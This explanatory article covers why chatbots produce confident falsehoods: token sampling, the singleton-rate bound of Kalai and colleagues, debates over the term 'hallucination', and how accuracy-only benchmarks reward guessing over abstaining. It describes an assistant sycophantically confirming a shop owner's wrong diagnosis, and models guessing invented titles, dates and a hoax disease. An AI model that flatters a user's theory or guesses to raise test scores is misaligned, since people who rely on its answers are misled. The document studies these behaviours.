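# Confident wrong answers from chatbots, and how a user and an assistant pursue a false diagnosis together

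## What a confident wrong answer is and how a chatbot comes to write one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are programs that generate text, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and they reported the answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the paper's first author, so the right answer was not in doubt. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning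 and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai's actual dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

All three wrong titles are plausible because they name topics a machine-learning researcher might well have written about and follow the usual form of a dissertation title. ChatGPT also gave the correct university and a year that was off by only one. A reader who did not already know the answer would see no reason in the wording to check it.

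### How a model writes a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. It may take in the name DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1, probably because it works with tokens rather than single letters.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software around it then draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

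p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has written "The dissertation is entitled" and no title is much more probable than the others. To use invented figures, "Boosting" might have a probability of 4%, "Efficient" 3% and "Algebraic" 2%, with the rest spread over hundreds of other openings. The model still has to pick one. If it picks "Efficient", then "Algorithms" becomes a very likely next word, "for" is even more likely after that, and a few steps later there is a complete, grammatical title. Most of the uncertainty was in the first word or two, and a reader can't see it in the finished sentence. A second run may produce a different title just as fluently. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem with a simpler question. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew,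 it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

No step in this loop looks the answer up in a record, even when the answer is correct. When the training text repeats a fact often, such as Einstein's birthday, nearly all the probability falls on the right tokens, so the draw is almost always correct.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. It may well continue a question with another question, since lists of questions are common in writing. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, on ratings of its replies and on tasks they can score, such as mathematics problems. Post-training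 can also teach abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". The model can still produce plausible falsehoods after both stages, because some facts are too rare in the text for it to learn and most tests give no credit for abstaining.

A finished model's replies also depend on its context, which is all the text it reads when writing a reply. The context includes the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and the model's own earlier replies. Chatting does not normally change the model's internal numbers. The model works from the transcript so far, so a wrong title in its first reply becomes part of the input to its second. If the user then asks what the third chapter was about, a likely reply is a description of a chapter that fits the title.

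Many current chatbots search the web or write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both methods add text to the context and can help a lot, but the chatbot still writes its answer one token at a time. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word out, but it is also the model that wrongly placed Kalai at Harvard.

### What counts as a hallucination

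An error like the wrong dissertation title is usually called a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper, defines the term in much the same way. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, and "presents as fact" excludes fiction and answers openly marked as guesses.

Researchers also sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, calls output "intrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the context, and "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data and the context can neither support nor refute it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model writes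 in its summary that the regulator rejected it, the error is intrinsic. The claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885 is extrinsic, since no such animal ever existed.

Some chatbot errors contradict the text the user supplied, and others are false claims about the world. Someone using a chatbot to diagnose a computer fault or an illness can catch only the first kind by rereading the conversation. For example, they can scroll up to see that the chatbot misreported a log file, but not to find out that it invented a drug's side effect.

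The same answer can also meet one standard and fail the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when asked the year Google was founded, although the text it was given says 2001. The answer is true, but the paper counts it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text. HalluLens does not count an answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data but is now out of date, though everyday usage would. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such definitions. Judging whether a statement is factual requires an outside authority on the world, but hallucination in this narrower sense can be judged using only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

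That is a sensible way to build a test, but a person with a rash or a crashing server cares whether the statement is true, so the plain definition above suits them better. The drawback is that figures from different tests may not measure the same thing.

The plain definition also doesn't specify whether a hallucination is a mistake, a guess or a lie. Among people, the difference is in the speaker's state of mind. A mistaken person believes the falsehood, a person who guesses has no good grounds for any particular answer but gives one anyway, and a liar wants the listener to accept a statement the liar believes is false. The birthday answers look most like guesses, because a model with one wrong date firmly stored would presumably have repeated it. A misconception that appears thousands of times in the training text would be more like a mistake, and the model would repeat it on most runs.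 A lie would require something like an internal record of the true answer and a goal of hiding it, and the dissertation case shows no sign of either.

Chatbots were still making guesses of this kind in late 2025. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) replaced the dissertation question with "What does PGGB stand for?" and put it to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025. GPT-5 said the letters have several meanings and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match. None of the three abstained or asked where the user had seen the letters, though Kalai and colleagues would expect a reliable human assistant to do so.

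### The dispute over the name

"Hallucination" comes from the study of perception, where it means seeing or hearing something that is not there. Applied to a chatbot, the word implies that the system misperceived the world and accurately reported what it perceived, which suggests better input as the remedy. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but concede that the error differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

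Some writers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give, with full conviction, where their memory has a gap. The word implies that the error comes from missing knowledge, which fits the dissertation case fairly well, but researchers do not agree on how to use it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist however one runs the model. The paper contrasts these with "semantic illusions", errors that a model makes even though it has the relevant information. People make the same kind of error when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

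*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. A model that gives a new wrong birthday every time might satisfy both definitions, but one that repeats the same wrong date however users rephrase the question satisfies only the first.

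The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both words in 2024 and proposed "bullshit", in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay "On Bullshit". In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that liars misrepresent the facts and their own beliefs about them, while bullshitters may do neither but necessarily misrepresent what they are up to, which he calls their "enterprise".

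Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a language model's function is to produce text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. The same process produces its true and false sentences, so it is misleading to call the false ones malfunctions. They are most confident that the output is "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They suggest more tentatively that it is also "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. In either case, the cause is the model's design, and connecting the model to better sources would not remove it.

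They are right that one process produces both kinds of sentence. Their inference from this to indifference to truth is weaker because it relies on pretraining, whereas ChatGPT is also post-trained, and developers now reward models for correct answers on many tasks. The two sides arguably disagree about whether a history of such rewards amounts to anything like a concern for truth. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, though he thinks the way the argument fails teaches something about what language models are for. Most researchers still write "hallucination", and the word does little harm to a reader who takes it as a label for the output and looks elsewhere for the cause.

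### Three kinds of confidence

People who call a chatbot's answer confident may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

Confidence may mean the probability that the model assigns to its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to compute it, including the probability of a single token, the probability of the whole sequence and a version that corrects for length. Without that correction, a long answer can have a tiny probability even if hardly any word in it was in doubt, because its probability is the product of many numbers below one. The probability also applies to a particular wording, even though an answer's truth depends on its meaning, so a model that divides its probability among five phrasings of one correct answer may look unsure of each.

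"Confidence" may mean how sure the model says it is, for example "I am 90% sure". The model generates the "90%" token by token, like the rest of its reply. The number is therefore not a direct readout of the underlying probability, and it may track that probability well or badly.

Or they may mean the assured tone of the prose. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures tone separately, using a second language model to score it from 0.0 for hesitant language to 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt. On this scale, "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance". The three wrong dissertation titles would presumably score near the top, although no chatbot had attached a number to its answer and the underlying probabilities may have been low. Tone is often the only one of the three that a reader sees.

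Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can check either the probabilities a model computes or the confidence it states, and the two checks can give different results.

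A source can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Calibrated statements can also sound unnatural. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which is about the right confidence for a blind guess, though a sensible assistant that could only guess would abstain.

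### Settling on a wrong cause together

A wrong title is one false answer to one question. Many conversations run longer, and the user often brings the first idea.

Suppose the checkout page of a woman's online shop starts failing for some customers. She asks an assistant whether her database update on Tuesday could be to blame. The assistant says it could, and explains that an update can slow certain queries until the page times out. She pastes in a log that contains one slow query. The assistant treats this as confirmation and suggests some settings to change. The changes seem to help a little, and by evening she is reversing the whole update on the assistant's advice. The real cause is an expired security certificate on one of the shop's two servers.

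This is a false diagnosis, a wrong explanation of an observed problem that then guides what people do next. The same can happen with illness, as when someone blames a new medicine for tiredness that has another cause. A false diagnosis can form without any hallucination. Database updates can slow queries, and the log did contain a slow query. The shop owner suggested that the update was to blame and the assistant gave reasons to believe it, perhaps partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Each exchange added more text blaming the database to the context for the next reply. Neither of them had checked when the failures started, which was on Monday, a day before the update.

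## Why training on text produces plausible falsehoods

The assistant in the shop owner's story may never have stated anything false, but the chatbots that invented dissertation titles did. Pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, explains much of why they did. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically, in a September 2025 preprint and again in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, that pretraining leads to some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true.

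Part of the difficulty is that the training text isn't labelled true or false. Programs that recognise animals in photographs learn from pictures that people have marked "cat" or "dog", but a language model gets fluent sentences and no list of false ones to compare them with. Labels would help with only some questions, though. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues imagine labelling each photograph with the pet's birthday instead. A photograph doesn't show when a dog was born, so even a very good program would get the birthdays wrong for dogs it hadn't seen before.

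Proving that a base model must make such errors is harder than it looks, because some language models make none. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that copies random documents from an error-free collection. But both are bad at matching the probabilities of the language as a whole, which is the goal of pretraining. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of text.

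### Recognising a valid answer

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with the seemingly easier task of recognising one. They imagine a test called "Is it valid?", in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, has to mark each statement "valid" or "error". Its misclassification rate is the share it gets wrong, which would be one half if it tossed a coin.

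A language model can classify statements as valid or wrong without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It marks a statement valid if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27%. A model that has learned the birthday gives the right date a probability far above the cut-off and each wrong date a probability far below it, so it classifies them all correctly.

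Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any language model trained on error-free text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration

The error rate is the probability that what the model writes is false. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the cut-off, so the model marks every date as an error, including the true one. True statements make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. The miscalibration term is zero here, so the minimum error rate is twice one half minus 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

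The proof treats two kinds of misclassification separately. In one, the model rates a wrong answer above the cut-off. That answer is only one of many errors that could appear in the test, but the model writes it fairly often, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Suppose the model rates some true answers below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives its low-rated answers about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true ones can take up very little of that total, because there are few of them and each is below the cut-off, so the rest must go to wrong answers.

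In this formula, "miscalibration" means only the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those answers make up. Pretraining tends to close this gap. If those answers make up 50% of the text but the model gives them a total probability of 60%, scaling down their probabilities together would improve its predictions. Training keeps making such adjustments until they stop helping.

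The errors come from fitting the model to the probabilities of language, so a different architecture trained for the same purpose would be subject to the same bound. The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Under the bound, a model's error rate depends on how well it can tell valid statements from invalid ones. Because spelling follows patterns, a model that has read a great deal of English will give "Greatings. How kan eye help?" a tiny probability even if it has never seen that exact string. Its misclassification rate on spelling is therefore close to zero, and the bound allows an error rate close to zero as well. Patterns don't help with birthdays. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" are equally good English, and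 only someone who has seen the dates can tell that one is true and the other false.

The number of birthday errors to expect therefore depends on how many people the training text leaves out. Nobody can count those people directly, but their share can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. She nearly missed the species she saw only once, so if there are many of them, she probably missed many others. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the "missing mass".

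For a language model, a question that the training text answers exactly once is like a species seen once. Kalai and colleagues call the share of such training examples the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are missing from the text altogether. The errors fall mainly on these missing people, because the model may well have memorised a birthday that appears only once.

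Kalai and colleagues use a neat trick to get from the missing people to an error rate. The model has never seen these people's birthdays, so its output cannot depend on them. One may as well imagine that someone draws the true dates at random after training has finished. Every date is then equally likely to be right, and on these people the model does no better at the "Is it valid?" test than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate on them is one half, the 2 in the bound cancels the half, and the minimum error rate comes out close to the missing mass. Since the singleton rate estimates the missing mass, the result for N training examples is:

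error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration

This holds with at least 99% probability. The 2 is there because each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for the chance that the training text is an unlucky sample.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the sum is:

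0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000) / √100,000,000 = 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

So at least about 18% of the model's answers, minus the miscalibration, would be wrong. If the miscalibration were 5 percentage points, the minimum would be 13%. With a million examples, the sampling term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives no minimum. This means the proof can guarantee less about small collections of text, not that they are safer.

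Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated program that memorises every date it sees. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the birthday example, this program would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time. For facts of this kind, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can be sure of reaching.

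Models rarely get country capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) is zero. They are more likely to make mistakes about dates that appear in a single obituary or details from the minutes of one town meeting. Likewise, a user should expect better answers about the usual dose of a common painkiller than about an error code mentioned once on a forum, although both answers may sound equally sure.

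### Errors with other causes

Publications fit this account less well. Authors publicise their work, so a book or article usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publisher's site and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a minimum, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is reasonable, but it means that only a well-calibrated model with fewer errors than the minimum could contradict the theory, and a high error rate never could. Kalai's own dissertation is presumably mentioned in several places online, so the wrong titles may result more from poor storage than from missing text.

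Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to a poor model, meaning one that represents the problem badly or has not been fitted to it well. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old kind of program that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Because it uses only the words "out of", it makes the same prediction for both sentences. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are probably another example, since a reasoning model counts them correctly with no new facts about the world.

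A model may also do badly on questions that differ from those in its training text, even if it does well on familiar ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models could get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong for this reason. A software fault that appears only with one odd combination of versions would also be unfamiliar.

The model's training text may also have included something false. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease, bixonimania, to find out whether chatbots would repeat made-up medical information. Blue light from screens supposedly caused the disease, whose symptoms were sore eyes and darkened skin around them. The team described it in a blog post and then in two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

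The hoax was deliberately easy for a careful reader to spot. The suffix "-mania" belongs to psychiatry and makes no sense for an eye complaint. The lead author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and credited some of its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

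Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots might have suggested the disease to people with sore eyes who did not know its name. Some researchers missed the jokes too. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. After the press reported the experiment, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

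A chatbot could have learned the false claim in training or found it through a web search while answering. In either case, the model is repeating a source, whereas in the birthday case it was guessing at a missing fact. The reply is still a hallucination in the ordinary sense, although a definition that compares output with the training data might not count it. The claim's rarity probably made the problem worse, because many pages contradict a popular myth, but hardly anyone had reason to write that bixonimania was not real before the hoax was exposed. Post-training reduces some such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but developers can train a model only against falsehoods they know about.

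### What the proof assumes

The assumption that the training text contains no errors is false, but it makes the result stronger. If a model trained only on true statements produces falsehoods, one trained on the web will presumably produce more. Kalai and colleagues also assume that users' questions resemble those in the training text. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails.

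The singleton result covers only arbitrary facts, where the right answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech in 2024, proved an earlier version of the result. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala separated arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn by observation, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. Sums are systematic and birthdays are close to arbitrary, but many facts people ask about are somewhere in between. A surname is some guide to nationality, and a drug's chemical family is some guide to its side effects. A model can do better than chance on such questions without having seen the answer, so the singleton rate will overstate the errors it has to make. Kalai and Vempala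 did consider a looser version, which allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor.

*Innovation* (2026) points out another weakness of the 2024 result. The 2024 lower bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. This might suggest that developers could cure hallucination by collecting more text, and the paper derives new lower bounds to complement the old one. More text would certainly help with facts that people write down repeatedly, but it helps less with facts like those in obituaries, where each new batch introduces new people.

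The result also depends on calibration. The program that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on an answer that the training text seldom gives, so its miscalibration is close to 1 and the minimum error rate disappears. Base models tend to be calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores. The minimum therefore applies to base models, but the chatbots people use have been through post-training, and its effect on their errors depends largely on whether it rewards guessing.

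### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, this would explain why the share of false records stayed well below 100%.

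These models can also fail because they use only the previous item, so they can easily attach one film's director to another film's year. With the number of records fixed, more repetition also means fewer distinct films to mix up. Some of the effect may therefore come from the models' limited context rather than from missing facts.

Miao and Kearns then gave further training to four small language models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again the models hallucinated less when fewer of the facts were singletons. More surprisingly, making calibration worse on purpose could also reduce hallucination. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training, on a set with a singleton rate of about 28%, the smallest T5 model became overconfident about those people and its hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models,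 late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%.

The 40% drop would do little for someone who asks about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write biographies without specifying the subjects. If some people appear ten times as often in the training data, the model will presumably write about them more. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a particular person's details, its accuracy was roughly the same as before the repetition.

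The experiments support the theory's main claim, that rare facts and good calibration together produce errors. But they used small models and tidy artificial data, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so an independent test on a large model's real training text would add considerable evidence.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue more broadly that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output for each input. Their argument uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

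A table could have a row for every possible language model and a column for every possible question. An answer key could then give question 1 an answer that differs from model 1's, question 2 an answer that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model would get at least one question wrong by this key. If the answer to each question also had to differ from those of all earlier models, every model would get infinitely many wrong.

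The proof is valid, but its answer key was constructed only to make the models wrong, so real facts about medicine or software may not resemble it. Xu and colleagues also offer more concrete cases, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. At 50 letters there are more than a quadrillion strings, and no existing model could write them all out. They concede that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling someone's birthday is such a problem, so the theorem cannot explain why a chatbot gets it wrong.

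*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument and adds the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer this for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. The paper's proof that every model fails on infinitely many ordinary questions contains a slip. The proof needs to assign each model infinitely many questions, but its formula, k mod (k+1), always equals k and so assigns each model only one. Xu and colleagues' version does not have this fault, so the conclusion still holds.

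A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. If it failed only on questions more than a thousand pages long, it would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even though the set of failures stays infinite. They conclude that when models fail in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm. This does not conflict with the singleton result, because for arbitrary facts, "enough" data would presumably have to answer nearly every question people are likely to ask, and nobody has written that text about obscure people.

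Kalai and colleagues reply more simply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and they write that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside sources such as databases.

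The remaining dispute is mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count "I don't know" as a failure because it differs from the correct output. But for a person with a rash or a crashing server, "I don't know" is much better than a false diagnosis, and by that standard Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument. No model can answer every question correctly, but it can avoid stating falsehoods by leaving some questions unanswered.

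To avoid all errors in the birthday example, a model would have to abstain on about a fifth of the questions that a calibrated base model would try to answer, and it would need some way to identify those questions.

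## Why tests and ratings teach models to guess

A model that abstained on every birthday it hadn't learned would avoid those errors, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models wouldn't reward it for abstaining. These tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. Suppose two models have learned none of the birthdays of 1,000 people. One that guesses a date for each person would score about 2.7 points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" would score zero. The guessing model would rank slightly higher, even though about 997 of its answers would be false.

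Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. At least one possible answer must have a probability above zero of being correct, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

This holds for any model, including one that searches the web, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Better models will face this choice less often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it will never disappear, because some real questions can't be answered however capable the model is.

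Binary grading also discourages milder kinds of caution. If a question asks for a date, a guess of "30 September" might earn a point, but "sometime in autumn" won't, even if it's true. Asking the user what they meant earns nothing either.

### What the popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is in ten benchmarks, or standard tests, drawn from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. The tests included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, repairs to real software and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

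The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even WildBench may favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that its grader is told to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could easily score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which can further reward guessing.

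Ten tests is a small sample, but these were influential, and Google and OpenAI quoted results from several of them when they released models. Some tests do reward abstention, but they seldom appear on the main leaderboards. One includes a question about which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made more than three times as many errors. If the test subtracted a point for each error, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.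 GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to a lack of knowledge. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### Charging for wrong answers

Some exam boards discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models and stating the penalty in the question. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

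If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is above zero only when p is greater than t. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above the target, and worse when it is below.

With a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Under binary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. The text of the 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this target as 2, but the preprint's formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

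A test can also give points for abstaining instead of deducting them for wrong answers. A correct answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the target t is 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by guessing and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it should still abstain.

Penalties for errors are an old idea in machine learning, but most earlier tests that used them didn't disclose them to the model. Kalai and colleagues call a test that discloses its scoring an "open rubric" test. They argue that disclosure matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift could do far more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. A model that isn't told the penalty may lose marks simply because its designers assumed a different one. With disclosure, the same model can in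 principle do well whatever the penalty is.

They also want developers to add these rules to tests already in use, rather than write more tests for hallucination. A new test that rewards abstention would have little effect if the nine popular tests described above still gave no credit for it.

### An experiment with announced penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

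In the ordinary, closed-rubric condition, each model saw only the question. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt also stated the reward for abstaining, at confidence targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties, first without and then with the consistency check.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
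|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from about 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, although it removed about four wrong answers for every correct one it lost.

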